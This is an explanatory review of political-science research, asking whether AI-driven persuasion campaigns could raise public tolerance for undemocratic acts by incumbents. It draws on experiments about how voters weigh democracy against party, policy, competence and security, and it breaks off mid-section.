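# Could AI persuasion campaigns raise public tolerance for undemocratic acts by incumbents?

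## What tolerance means and how it is measured

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democracy by leaders who came to power through elections. It rarely involves soldiers. A government might enlarge a court, move an election date or refuse to recognise a vote count, usually with a legal argument, and in most cases it still has to face voters afterwards. That gives the public some power. An incumbent (the person or party in office) has much more reason to leave the rules alone if it expects people to vote it out or protest for weeks than if it expects them to grumble and carry on.

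An undemocratic act is a use of office that weakens fair elections, independent courts or other limits on power, whether or not the law permits it. Tolerance means not punishing such an act. People may tolerate it because they approve of it or don't see it as undemocratic, or they may disapprove but support the leader anyway. An AI persuasion campaign is the organised use of AI-written messages or conversations to change many people's political views. Whether such a campaign could raise tolerance depends on what it would have to change in people's minds.

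### Three acts and their legitimate versions

Postponing an election is not necessarily undemocratic. In *When is it democratic to postpone an election?*, James and Alihodzic counted at least 69 countries and territories that put off elections between February and August 2020, as COVID-19 spread. They distinguish seven kinds of election that did not take place or did not count. They call a plain power grab a cancellation, and their examples include Venezuelan votes that Nicolás Maduro's government put off between 2016 and 2018 to weaken the opposition or wait out bad opinion polls. Many other delays have nothing to do with staying in power. Nigeria's electoral commission moved the 2019 national elections back a week because of logistical problems. In the United Kingdom, if a party's candidate dies shortly before a parliamentary election, the contest in that constituency is halted until a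 new one can take place.

Incumbents can also use an emergency as a pretext for delaying elections. In 2020 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary passed a law that barred elections and referendums until the state of emergency ended, and set no end date. The opposition asked for a 90-day limit. James and Alihodzic would class a delay that gives the incumbent an electoral advantage with the cancellations, even if a real disaster prompted it. They suspect that making the decision openly, with all the major parties taking part, matters more than which option is chosen. Postponement is therefore an undemocratic act when the incumbent uses it to keep or strengthen its hold on office. A time-limited delay that all parties accept in an emergency does not count.

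Court-packing means adding or replacing judges so that a court favours those in power. The familiar method is to create new seats, but *Comparative court packing* (Kosar and Sipulova, 2023) also applies the term to reducing the number of sitting judges and to swapping them for others. Hungary's government packed the Supreme Court by enlarging it, changing the rules for nominating justices and then giving the new posts to party loyalists (Clayton, 2022, *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*).

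Steps like these can be entirely legal. Ingham (2025) points out in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* that a president who nominated extra allies to the Supreme Court would break no written rule, because the US Constitution does not fix the Court's size. Such steps can even be desirable. A country emerging from dictatorship, for example, may have good reason to add judges to a court that the old regime staffed. Kosar and Sipulova therefore ask whether such a plan has a legitimate aim.

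Result reversal means setting aside or changing the outcome of an election that has already taken place. Courts sometimes do this properly. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 presidential election after finding it neither transparent nor verifiable, and Malawi's Constitutional Court annulled the 2019 presidential result over widespread irregularities. A Romanian case in late 2024 prompted the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, to set out when a court may cancel a result. Cancellation is a last resort, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission urgent report on the cancellation of election results* (2025). The irregularities must be serious enough that they may have changed the outcome, the affected parties must get a hearing, and the court must give reasons based on clearly established facts. An incumbent who pressures officials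 to discard a defeat meets none of these conditions.

A citizen who hears only that the government has delayed an election or replaced some judges cannot tell whether the act was undemocratic. She has to judge the government's motive and the procedure it followed, relying mostly on what others tell her.

### How public reaction restrains a leader

No outside authority can force a government to hold an election, since the government commands the police and the army. Political scientists therefore say that democracy has to be self-enforcing, meaning that leaders must find it in their own interest to obey the rules. The threat of a public backlash can be one reason they do.

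*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) presents a simple mathematical model of this threat. A ruler faces *n* citizens, and each citizen who protests suffers a personal loss *c* whether or not the protest works. The ruler falls only if at least *k* citizens protest, where *k* is two or more. A citizen who expects nobody else to protest stays at home, because she would lose *c* and change nothing. If everybody reasons this way, the ruler can keep all the country's wealth and stay in power even when misery is widespread, since no single citizen can improve matters by acting differently.

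The argument builds on Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), which treats the policing of leaders as a problem of coordination among citizens. In Clayton's summary of the model, citizens have to agree on which principles are fundamental and on when a leader has violated one. Their expectations of each other also matter. Ingham describes "conditional defenders" of democracy, who will join in resisting an abuse of power if they believe enough others will too.

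In a hypothetical city, 3,000 people would protest against a suspended election if they thought the protest would succeed, and success takes 1,000 protesters. All 3,000 turn out if each expects the others to come, but nobody does if each expects only a few hundred, and the incumbent then concludes that nobody minds. Resistance can therefore collapse because people stop expecting one another to turn out, even if their values stay the same and they like the act no better than before.

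Clear, public violations make it easier for citizens to coordinate. In Fearon's account, a fixed election date helps because everybody can see it pass without a vote and knows that everybody else has seen it. A slow accumulation of small measures includes no event that everyone notices at once. Ingham adds that acts of doubtful legitimacy do lasting damage even when they turn out to be within the rules. Some citizens sincerely think the act is fine, while others sincerely protest. Each group suspects the other of caring only about its own party, and members of both become less willing to rely on their fellow citizens next time.

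*Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a study of international election observers, reports that post-election protests are more likely and last longer when observers have published critical findings. This fits the argument that shared information helps people coordinate, though observers presumably write their harshest reports about the worst elections, which might have led to protests anyway.

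The three acts leave citizens with different ways to punish the incumbent. A voter can punish court-packing privately and on her own by voting against the incumbent at the next election. If the incumbent postpones the election, she has to wait to vote, and if the incumbent reverses the result, her vote has already been overridden. Protest matters more in these two cases, and it depends more than any other response on what other people do.

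### Four steps at which restraint can fail

Before any of this reaches the incumbent, each citizen has to get through four steps. She must:

1. notice the act;
2. see it as undemocratic;
3. disapprove of it;
4. act on that disapproval, by changing her vote or by protesting.

The incumbent escapes punishment if any step fails, but the steps fail for very different reasons. One person may never have heard about the new judges. Another may know about them but believe they will clean up a corrupt court. A third may recognize a power grab and welcome it because her own party is behind it.

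Voters can disapprove of an undemocratic act and still vote for the government responsible. Marta, an invented example, is a nurse who has backed the governing party for ten years. The government postpones regional elections by a year, citing the cost, without consulting the opposition. Marta thinks this breaks the rules of fair play and tells a pollster that she strongly disapproves. At the next national election, only the governing party and the main opposition party can win. She likes the government's plan for hospitals, which the opposition wants to cut. If she scored the two issues, the hospital plan would count five points for the government and the postponement two points against it, so she votes for the government. A poll about the postponement would count her as a critic, even though her vote helps keep the incumbent in office.

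Polish voters behaved much like Marta in an experiment reported in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (Jacob, 2024). Participants first chose between candidates from the two main political camps in an imaginary runoff. They then learned whether their candidate had won and how the candidate had behaved afterwards. Some winners refused to appoint members of another party to the electoral commission, and some losers refused to concede. Participants generally disapproved of this conduct in the candidate they had picked, but it had little or no effect on whether they would support that candidate at the next election. Better-informed and more liberal participants criticised the conduct more sharply, but they didn't reliably withdraw their support either. A runoff is a demanding test because a disappointed voter can do little except help the rival camp, but voters face the same choice in many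 real elections.

The four steps also explain why broad agreement that democracy is good predicts so little. A person can endorse democracy in a survey without giving up a tax cut or voting for a party she dislikes, as Marta would have had to. Graham and Svolik (2020) argue in *Democracy in America?* that such survey questions overstate Americans' commitment to democracy for this reason. When they made people choose between candidates, only a little over a tenth deserted an otherwise attractive candidate who took an undemocratic position.

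People who endorse democracy mean different things by the word. Clayton, reviewing earlier research, notes that some see it chiefly as majority rule, others as the protection of rights, and others as the results a government delivers. A citizen who equates democracy with majority rule may see nothing wrong when an elected majority reshapes a court. In *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025) examine how people's understanding of democracy in Poland affects whether they recognise a violation and, through that, how they vote.

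### Experiments and units

A poll can show that government supporters object less than other people to postponing an election, but it cannot easily show why, because the two groups differ in many other ways. To isolate a cause, researchers randomly vary one detail of the question and compare the answers.

In a candidate-choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented politicians whose traits the researchers vary at random. Graham and Svolik gave each participant 16 pairs of candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party and in two policy positions. Some profiles also listed support for an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party. Others instead listed something harmless, such as having served on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule. Suppose candidates with the harmless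 item win 50 percent of their contests and candidates with the undemocratic measure win 42 percent. Because the researchers assigned these items at random, the undemocratic measure explains the gap, apart from sampling error.

That gap is 8 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. It is also a fall of 16 percent, since 8 is 16 percent of 50. The second figure sounds twice as large, though both describe the same result.

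A vignette experiment uses a short invented story instead of a pair of candidates. Half of 1,000 participants might read that a government delayed an election after a flood with the consent of every party, and the other half that it did so over the opposition's objections. If 70 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second approve, the lack of consent lowered approval by 25 percentage points. Vignettes work well for studying how people judge a single act and its justification, while candidate pairs better show how much people will give up to punish the act.

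Both designs usually tell participants about the act, so they reveal little about whether people would notice it in ordinary life. A design that records only votes also cannot show which of the later steps failed. A participant who still votes for the offending candidate may have found the act acceptable, or may have hated it but cared more about taxes. Jacob avoided this problem by asking separately about approval, respect for democratic principles and the next vote. *Democracy I Like*, an experiment in Germany and Poland, also measured reactions beyond vote choice, on the grounds that citizens can express discontent in many ways.

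Studies of persuasion often report their results in standard deviations (SDs), a unit based on how widely answers are spread. This makes it possible to compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a scale from 0 to 100. When answers follow the usual bell shape, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. If approval of a postponement averages 40 on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, and a message raises the average to 45, the effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 SD. A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of the original distribution past roughly 8 percent of the other respondents. It may not change any votes, because someone can become five points more approving of the postponement and still cast the same ballot.

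The last unit, the intent-to-treat effect, is the average effect on everyone assigned to receive a message, including those who never opened it. Suppose a campaign sends a message to 1,000 people, 300 read it, and reading it raises their approval of a postponement by 10 points while the other 700 don't change their views. The intent-to-treat effect is 3 points, which is 10 multiplied by the 30 percent who read it. In a paid survey, nearly everyone reads the message, so the intent-to-treat effect is close to the effect on readers. If only 50 of the 1,000 open the message on their own phones, the intent-to-treat effect is half a point, even if the effect on those who read it is still 10 points.

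## How voters weigh democracy against party, policy and security

Marta, the nurse who objected to the postponed elections and then voted for the government anyway, was adding up points. Graham and Svolik built a formal model out of this kind of addition. A voter gives each candidate a score and votes for whoever scores higher:

score = −Σ αₖ(xₖ − pₖ)² − δM

Here xₖ is the voter's favourite position on issue *k*, and pₖ is the candidate's position on it. The voter takes points off for the gap between them. Because the model squares the gap, one large disagreement takes off more points than several small ones that add up to the same distance. The weight αₖ is how much the voter cares about the issue, and Σ adds up the lost points over all the issues, including party. In the last term, which covers democracy, M is 0 if the candidate keeps to the rules and 1 if the candidate does something undemocratic,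 and δ (delta) is the number of points the voter takes off for it.

Everyone in the model dislikes undemocratic conduct equally. People differ only in what else they want, but those differences are enough to produce considerable tolerance of such conduct.

In a hypothetical election, taxes are the only issue, and positions run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right. The incumbent, who has just packed the constitutional court, is at 7, and the challenger is at 3. Two voters, Ana and Boris, are at 6 and 8. Both give taxes a weight of 1 and subtract 12 points from the incumbent's score for court-packing.

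| Voter | Incumbent's score before court-packing | Incumbent's score after | Challenger's score | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (position 6) | −1 | −13 | −9 | Challenger |
| Boris (position 8) | −1 | −13 | −25 | Incumbent |

Ana and Boris both prefer the incumbent at the start, and they object equally strongly to the incumbent's court-packing. Ana switches to the challenger and Boris doesn't, because the challenger is a tolerable second choice for her but a terrible one for him.

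The dividing line between them falls where the two candidates' scores are equal. If p₁ is the position of the offending candidate, who stands to the right, and p₂ is the other candidate's position, some algebra puts the line at

x = (p₁ + p₂)/2 + δ / (2α(p₁ − p₂))

The first part is the midpoint between the candidates, where the line would fall if neither acted undemocratically. The second part is how far the undemocratic act moves the line. In the example, the act moves it by 12 divided by 8, or 1.5, from 5 to 6.5. Voters between 5 and 6.5 abandon the incumbent, and everyone further right stays.

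Polarisation shrinks the group of deserters in two ways. Voters can drift away from the middle, which leaves fewer of them between 5 and 6.5. The candidates can also move apart. If the incumbent shifts to 9 and the challenger to 1, the line falls at 5.75 and Ana is now on the incumbent's side. She gives the incumbent −21 and the challenger −25. She still takes off 12 points for court-packing, but that no longer outweighs her preference for the incumbent's policies. A campaign could therefore raise tolerance without mentioning democracy, by convincing voters that the challenger is more extreme than they had thought.

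An incumbent can do this arithmetic too. In a working paper, Svolik, in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, asks how much an incumbent would manipulate an election if the only cost were the supporters it drove away. Let μ be the lead in vote share that manipulation adds, γ the strength of voters' dislike of it, and π the share of voters who sit at the two political extremes. With the candidates a distance *d* apart on a scale one unit long, the incumbent does best by choosing

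μ = d / (2γ(1 − π))

up to a ceiling of one half, which the model imposes. Suppose *d* is 0.5 and γ is 2. If no voters are bunched at the extremes, the incumbent adds a lead of 12.5 percentage points. The figure is 25 points if half the voters are there, and it reaches the ceiling of 50 points at three-quarters. The voters' dislike of cheating is the same throughout.

In a survey that Svolik ran in Venezuela in 2016, some invented candidates proposed to keep the electoral commission and Supreme Court in partisan hands instead of making them impartial. These candidates lost voters across as much as half of the ideological distance between Hugo Chávez, the former president, and Henrique Capriles, the opposition leader. But so few Venezuelans held views in that middle range that the candidates' vote share fell by as little as 20 percent.

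### What Americans would give up

Graham and Svolik ran a candidate-choice experiment in August and September 2018 in which 1,691 American voters made 21,604 choices. Each candidate won half the vote, by design, when both held harmless positions. When only one took an undemocratic position, that candidate's share fell to 38.3 percent, a loss of 11.7 percentage points.

A loss of that size would defeat most candidates in a close race. But the experiment mixed parties and policies at random, so many of the contests were unusual, such as two Democrats against each other or a Republican who stood to the left of the Democrat. When Graham and Svolik looked separately at contests between a Democrat and a more conservative Republican, they found a loss of only 3.5 points. Party and policy favor the same candidate in such contests, as they usually do in real ones, so a voter who wants to punish her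 party's candidate has to vote against both her party and her policy preferences.

If 3.5 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between them changes by about 7 percentage points. Only 5.1 percent of US House districts had a winning margin that small in 2016, and 15.2 percent did in 2018. In the other districts, by this estimate, the stronger party's candidate could openly take one of these undemocratic positions and still win.

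The results show that few people abandon their party's candidate over an undemocratic position. In contests between the two parties, 63.1 percent of participants chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate took such a position, and 54.8 percent did when their own candidate took one. That drop of 8.3 points is 13.1 percent of the candidate's original support, so about seven in eight supporters stayed. Most self-described strong partisans would rather elect a candidate who takes an undemocratic position than vote for the other party.

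Ignorance doesn't seem to explain this. One to three weeks before the experiment, the same participants rated a list of practices, and the vast majority correctly labelled the measures as undemocratic. The estimates hardly changed when Graham and Svolik replaced their own classification with each participant's rating. This suggests the problem lies in the last of the four steps, where people disapprove but don't act. But participants gave those ratings before they saw any of the candidates, so the experiment can't rule out the rival explanation from political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan, that people revise their idea of what is undemocratic once their own side does it.

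Graham and Svolik also estimated that voters penalised undemocratic behaviour 48 percent less when the candidate belonged to their own party. If Ana takes 12 points off an opponent for court-packing, she takes only about six off a candidate from her own party. Democrats and Republicans did this to a similar degree. Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022) describe a related pattern, "democratic hypocrisy", in which people favour giving elected leaders a free hand with democratic rules only while their own party is in power. An incumbent's supporters therefore take the offence less seriously, and they also have more to lose by defecting.

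Researchers disagree about what motivates voters to tolerate abuses by their own side. Gidengil, Stolle and Bergeron-Boutin (2022), in *The partisan nature of support for democratic backsliding*, studied how hostility towards the other party relates to support for backsliding in the United States and Canada. Wunsch and colleagues reviewed the evidence on party loyalty and called it mixed. They cite Gidengil and her co-authors as finding effects that differed between parties, and another team as finding no effect. If hostility were the main motive, reducing it should make people less tolerant of abuses by their own side, but it's not clear that this happens.

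The penalty also depended on the act. Candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1 points, and those who wanted a governor to ignore unfavourable court rulings lost 14.1. Candidates lost 10.6 points for supporting district boundaries drawn to gain two extra seats and 10.2 for supporting a ban on protests. Those with a tax conviction or reports of several extramarital affairs lost more than those with undemocratic positions. Graham and Svolik chose modest violations of the kind that American politicians have tried. No candidate in the experiment proposed postponing an election or throwing out its result, and voters might react more strongly to that.

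A special election for Montana's only House seat in May 2017 provided a test with real votes. On the eve of the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had been asking him about health care. The state's three major newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. By then election officials had more than 90 percent of the absentee ballots, so most absentee voters had voted without knowing about the assault.

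Graham and Svolik compared the change in the Republican vote from 2016 to 2017 among election-day voters with the change among absentee voters in the same precincts. This comparison removes anything that affected both groups alike, such as Gianforte's general appeal. In the 87 precincts with usable data, the assault reduced his vote share by 3.6 points among election-day voters. The loss came from politically moderate precincts, while voters in strongly Republican precincts largely overlooked the assault. Gianforte won the state by 50.2 percent to 44.1.

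This is only a rough match for an undemocratic act. Gianforte was a candidate and had no powers of that office to abuse, and voters may have been judging his temper more than his respect for a free press. They also had less than a day to take in the news. But the pattern matches the model's prediction, and it comes from votes rather than survey answers.

### Competent offenders

Voters might also tolerate undemocratic conduct from a competent leader. Frederiksen (2022), in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, tested this with about 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea. Participants judged pairs of invented candidates for president or prime minister. The candidates had good, average or bad reputations for managing the economy and fighting corruption, and some held undemocratic views, such as that court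 rulings don't count if another party appointed the judges.

Frederiksen expected competence to soften the penalty for undemocratic views, but competent candidates lost about as much support for them as incompetent ones. Competence did earn candidates extra support, though, which could more than make up for the loss. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023) point out in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)* that participants in all five countries preferred a competent candidate who broke democratic rules to an incompetent one who kept them. They reproduced the main result with new code, and it held when they left out people who had rushed or paid little attention.

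In his dissertation, *Support and Opposition to Undemocratic Politicians* (2023), Frederiksen reports the same pattern for party and policy. People gave more support to candidates whose party they liked or whose policies they shared, but undemocratic conduct reduced that support by roughly the same amount whichever candidate was responsible. He presents this as more encouraging than the American study's findings, because party loyalty doesn't stop people from recognising undemocratic conduct.

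Frederiksen's results fit the basic version of Graham and Svolik's model, in which the penalty for undemocratic behavior is the same for every candidate and tolerance comes entirely from the other things voters care about. They cast doubt on the additional idea that voters penalize their own party's candidates less. Some of that disagreement may come from the measure, since Frederiksen asked people how likely they were to support each candidate on a five-point scale, while Graham and Svolik made them choose one. On either account, a voter who strongly prefers an incumbent for other reasons can still support them even after penalizing them in full for undemocratic behavior.

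In an experiment with 2,100 people in England, Frederiksen tested whether voters are more likely to desert an undemocratic candidate of their own party when they have a more acceptable alternative than the main rival. Some participants could choose only between Labour and the Conservatives, while others could also choose the Liberal Democrats, who sit between them. The extra option didn't raise the number who deserted the candidate. Mostly, it led deserters to choose the Liberal Democrats instead of the main rival. Under English election rules, that could even help the undemocratic candidate by splitting the protest vote between two opponents.

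### Judges in Hungary

In April 2022, Hungarian voters gave Viktor Orbán a fourth consecutive term after his government had spent more than a decade weakening the courts and other checks. That result is awkward for any theory that voters protect democracy. For *Who tolerates democratic backsliding?*, Wunsch and Gessler (2023) asked a representative sample of Hungarians, a few months before the election, to choose between pairs of imaginary political leaders. Their analysis covers 1,829 people, each of whom made ten choices.

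The leaders differed on the role of judges. Some thought judges should check whether new laws respect the constitution. Others thought judges should not strike down laws that enjoy strong government support. The most extreme wanted to remove judges who got in the way of the government's programme, which comes close to court-packing. The leaders also had views on traditional culture, how to revive the economy and what a democratic government is for.

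Participants were 25 percentage points less likely to choose a leader who wanted to remove judges than one who backed judicial independence. No other attribute mattered as much. Openness to new cultural influences reduced a leader's chance of being chosen by 7 to 7.5 points, and the choice between direct payments to citizens, public investment and less bureaucracy made almost no difference. Wunsch and Gessler had expected voters to forgive attacks on the courts if the leader offered money or cultural conservatism. They found no sign of this in the sample as a whole.

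The study did find differences between groups. Poorer Hungarians liked direct payments more than richer ones did, and punished the removal of judges by about 3 points less. Religious people put more weight on protecting traditional values. The study describes these differences as a mosaic, in which Orbán can offer different groups different things and doesn't need one bargain that suits everybody. However, the gaps are only a few points wide and every group still rejected leaders who wanted to remove judges, so the gaps alone can't explain how the government kept winning.

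A better explanation is that the imaginary leaders had no party labels. The researchers omitted them because labels tend to overwhelm the effect of everything else. In the model, party is one of the strongest considerations voters weigh against undemocratic conduct, so omitting it was bound to make the penalty for such conduct look large. When asked directly about the three views of judges, supporters of Fidesz, Orbán's party, rated both illiberal views about one point higher on a seven-point scale than supporters of left-wing parties did.

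Wunsch and Gessler add two explanations. First, real leaders rarely announce that they want to weaken democracy, whereas the imaginary ones stated their views plainly. Second, Hungarian elections had become less fair by 2022, which made it harder for voters who wanted change to bring it about. If the first explanation is right, much of Hungary's tolerance for undemocratic acts comes from people who did not recognise them as undemocratic and would have objected if they had.

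### Safety and elections in Mexico

Fear of violence seems the most likely reason for people to give up democracy, and Mexicans have more cause for that fear than most. Mexico has recorded more than 460,000 killings since its government sent the army against drug cartels in 2006. *A Faustian Bargain?* (García-Ponce and Ríos-Figueroa, 2026) examines whether Mexican voters would trade democracy for security, using in-person interviews with 2,700 of them in July 2024.

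Participants compared pairs of imaginary societies instead of candidates. The societies differed in household income and in whether citizens could elect the president freely or had no elections. Violence in the participant's municipality and in the country as a whole could each be half, the same as or double its current level. The security forces either respected detainees' rights or tortured most detainees.

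Free elections mattered most, accounting for about 34 percent of the weight in people's decisions. Protection from torture came next with 24 percent, followed by income with 17, local violence with 15 and national violence with 10. The two democratic features together make up 58 percent, although the paper's introduction gives their share as 51. These percentages depend on the options people were given. If some of the societies had been ten times as violent as Mexico, violence would surely have counted for more.

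In a more direct test, participants on average did not care less about elections when violence got worse. Free elections raised the chance that they would pick a society by 17 to 19 percentage points, whether local violence halved, stayed the same or doubled. But in the most violent municipalities, the effect fell from about 20 points when local violence halved to about 14 when it doubled. People who had suffered a serious crime, or whose close family had, valued elections slightly more than others did but cared less about the treatment of detainees (about 10 points, against 14 for everybody else).

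Insecurity seems to raise tolerance for rough policing more easily than for cancelling elections. García-Ponce and Ríos-Figueroa cite a similar result from experiments by Neundorf and colleagues with more than 35,000 people in 32 countries. Many participants would accept weaker limits on the executive in exchange for prosperity, but would not give up free elections. An incumbent might therefore find it easier to pack a court than to cancel an election, at least if they promise order or growth in return.

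The study is weaker evidence about milder attacks on elections, because "no elections" is a far more drastic option than a one-year delay with a plausible excuse. The societies in the experiment also had no governing party, so respondents never had to choose between elections and a party they supported. García-Ponce and Ríos-Figueroa point out that Mexico's real government has amended the constitution to bring the judiciary under control and remained very popular while doing so. Its voters objected to a society without elections at least as much as opposition voters did, yet they support a government that is dismantling other checks on its power.

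### Whether votes are the right measure

Experiments that record only votes count people like Marta, who disapprove but still vote for their party, as tolerant. *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (Aarslew 2026) argues that studies of vote choice have therefore made the public look more indifferent than it is. Its three experiments with 8,800 Americans measured feelings towards the parties as well as votes.

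In the first experiment, participants imagined that one of the parties had won an election in their state. Some read that it had won fairly, and others that it had used misinformation or postal ballot fraud. When the participant's own party had cheated, only 6.4 percentage points more people said they would vote for the other party next time. But participants' warmth towards their own party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale (about 1.2 SD), a very large shift for a survey experiment, and their warmth towards the other party rose by 8 points.

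Subtler cheating had much smaller effects. In the second experiment, a party redrew electoral districts to its own advantage. Its supporters' warmth toward it fell by 4.4 points, or about 0.2 SD, and the share of them willing to vote for the other party rose by about 2 percentage points. In the third experiment, participants read about the redrawing in an article from either Fox News, which leans Republican, or MSNBC, which leans Democratic. The news moved votes by 3 points when it came from the outlet that leaned toward the participants' own party, and not at all when it came from the other outlet. This last result is only suggestive, because most of the differences between the two outlets were too small to distinguish from chance.

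Aarslew also let participants vote for an independent, and most of those who abandoned their party's candidate chose the independent over the other party's candidate. Others may abstain. In Graham and Svolik's American experiment, the more strongly participants preferred an undemocratic candidate, the more likely they were to say they would abstain. Abstaining hurts the undemocratic candidate half as much as switching to the opponent, because it takes one vote off the candidate's lead instead of two.

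This objection is sound as far as people's attitudes go. But disapproval does the incumbent little harm at the next election if people vote as before, as Jacob found in Poland. Cooler feelings would matter more if they built up over several scandals until supporters drifted away. Aarslew measured feelings only minutes after people read about the cheating, so his experiments can't show whether the change lasts. He does cite Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen (2023), who found that fewer Republicans on Twitter identified themselves with the party after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and that the drop persisted.

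Vote-choice experiments may also overstate how much voters punish undemocratic acts. Participants lose nothing by voting against an imaginary candidate, and Svolik argues that people who won't do even that are very unlikely to vote against a real one, let alone join a protest. Participants also learned of the offence without anyone denying it or changing the subject. The 3.5-point penalty that Graham and Svolik found in their most realistic contests may therefore be closer to the maximum than the minimum that real voters would impose for acts of that kind.

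### Trying to raise the penalty

How strongly voters punish undemocratic conduct might depend on how much danger they think democracy is in, although the studies so far treat it as a disposition voters already have. Frederiksen found some support for this idea when he compared experts' assessments of how governments behaved with the governments' approval ratings in 43 countries. He compared each country with itself over time, for example Hungary in 2018 with Hungary in 1992, rather than with other countries. Undemocratic conduct hurt a government's approval badly while democracy was young, but the effect disappeared once a country had long experience of democracy.

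Citizens of older democracies may believe that nothing serious can go wrong, but they also have stronger ties to parties, and fewer of them remember living under a dictatorship. The approval data can't separate these explanations, so Frederiksen tested the first one directly. In ten countries, including the United States, Brazil, India and Poland, he told some participants that democracy was at risk of breaking down, then had them judge candidates.

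Checks within the experiment showed that participants who received the warning saw democracy as considerably more fragile, yet they punished undemocratic candidates hardly any more than other participants did. Frederiksen allows that a short text may be too weak to change someone's broader sense of how democracy is doing. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect democracy with a warning.

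Frederiksen tried only to increase the penalty that voters impose for undemocratic behavior, so the failure to increase it is weaker evidence about whether a campaign could reduce it. A campaign might not need to reduce the penalty to raise tolerance, since voters who come to see the challenger as a disaster will accept more from the incumbent even if their principles haven't changed. In the United States, researchers have had more success with messages that correct people's exaggerated ideas of how willing their opponents are to break the rules. Frederiksen doubts that these messages would work as well in countries with several parties, where it is less obvious who the opponents are.

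## Whether citizens see an act as undemocratic, and what justifications change

Ana and Boris, the invented voters who weighed court-packing against taxes, both knew that the incumbent had done something undemocratic. Many real supporters may not see their incumbent's acts that way. A campaign doesn't need to excuse the act to Boris, who already accepts it to get the tax policy he wants. A good excuse matters much more with a voter who would object if she recognised the act as undemocratic.

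### How liking a policy changes the judgement

Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that people adjust their idea of what is democratic to fit their politics. Suppose a voter wants less immigration and hears that a senator has proposed cutting it and banning pro-immigration activists from protesting in public. She likes the cut but also believes in free speech. Krishnarajan describes two ways she can resolve the conflict by concluding that the senator did nothing undemocratic. She can ignore the ban and judge how democratic the senator's behaviour is by how much she likes the cut. Or she can consider whether the country will be better off instead of whether the senator kept to the rules, and reason that whatever is good for the country must be good for democracy.

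He tested this in October and November 2020 with 3,331 Americans, each of whom read four short stories about an unnamed senator. Some senators only did something ordinary, such as hosting a dinner for an interest group or proposing to change taxes. Others also broke a basic democratic rule. For example, one host promised the group a veto over immigration laws in return for campaign donations, and one senator who wanted lower taxes also wanted to bar trade union leaders from running for Congress for ten years. Every story had a left-wing and a right-wing version with the same offence, so in the left-wing tax story the senator wanted to bar business leaders instead.

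Participants first said whether they approved of the senator's behaviour, which let them express their feelings before the main question. They then rated on a five-point scale whether the behaviour made the country more or less democratic, and wrote down their reasons. The table shows how many judged the behaviour highly undemocratic.

| Senator's behaviour | Left-wing participants | Right-wing participants |
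|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, for a policy they opposed | 46% | 48% |
| Undemocratic, for a policy they opposed | 62% | 51% |
| Undemocratic, for a policy they favoured | 36% | 27% |

Both groups condemned an opponent who had broken no rule more often than an ally who had broken one. The share of right-wing participants who condemned a left-wing senator was only three percentage points higher when the senator had broken the rules.

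Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of participants were far enough to the left or right to show the most extreme form of this bias. On average, people in those groups rated an undemocratic act for a policy they liked as at least as democratic as an ordinary act for a policy they disliked. The left and the right also disagreed more about blatant offences, such as banning protests, than about subtler ones, such as putting false statements in a campaign advertisement. This counts against the idea that a clear violation helps citizens coordinate against a leader, because everyone may notice the act and still disagree about whether it is a violation.

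People may use "undemocratic" as an insult, for example to say that they hate a tax rise. To address this, Krishnarajan asked participants, before they read any stories, to choose the feature of democracy that mattered most to them. After each story, he asked how the senator's behaviour affected that feature, so someone who had chosen free and fair elections had to say whether elections would become less free and fair. The bias persisted, even when the senator had violated the feature the participant had chosen.

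The reasons participants wrote down fit this pattern. People whose ratings followed their politics tended to write about immigration, taxes, health care and the country, while other participants used words like "prohibit", "protest" and "freedom". Still, however carefully a researcher words the question, loyal supporters can give whatever answer makes their side look good, so some of the measured bias may come from people who know what the senator did.

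In February 2021 Krishnarajan ran the central part of the experiment in 22 democracies, with more than 28,000 participants, and found much the same pattern in most of them. In Taiwan and Tunisia, the results for right-wing participants were too weak to distinguish from chance. Right-wing participants in India rated both left-wing and right-wing behaviour as less democratic, and the results in Israel followed no consistent pattern. He speculates that immigration may be a security question in these countries as well as a domestic one.

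People showed the bias more in countries where democracy had recently declined, and less in old, well-functioning democracies. Supporters may learn to excuse undemocratic acts by living under an incumbent who commits them, or such incumbents may weaken democracy more where supporters already excuse these acts. Comparing countries at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

These findings can be reconciled with Graham and Svolik's, though the two seem to conflict because Graham and Svolik's participants correctly labelled undemocratic practices and then voted for candidates who favoured them. A person can know that closing polling stations is undemocratic in general and fail to apply that knowledge when her own side closes some for a cause she believes in. Liking the policy also weakens this judgement but doesn't eliminate it. On average, participants rated undemocratic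 behaviour as less democratic than ordinary behaviour, and more than a quarter of each camp strongly condemned it in a senator whose policy they shared.

If Krishnarajan is right, a government might make an act look more democratic without defending the act. Marta, the nurse who objected to the postponed regional elections, might object less if the government persuaded her that the delay would pay for new hospital wards. His experiment doesn't test this directly, because he measured participants' existing political views and did not try to change them.

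### What an elected majority may do

Some people may sincerely believe that whatever a popularly elected leader does is democratic because the people chose the leader, even if it weakens the courts or other limits on power. *The Majoritarian Threat to Liberal Democracy* (Grossman, Kronick and colleagues, 2021) calls them majoritarians. The paper focuses mainly on acts that are formally legal but break unwritten rules, as most court-packing does. Two survey experiments in the United States supported its argument.

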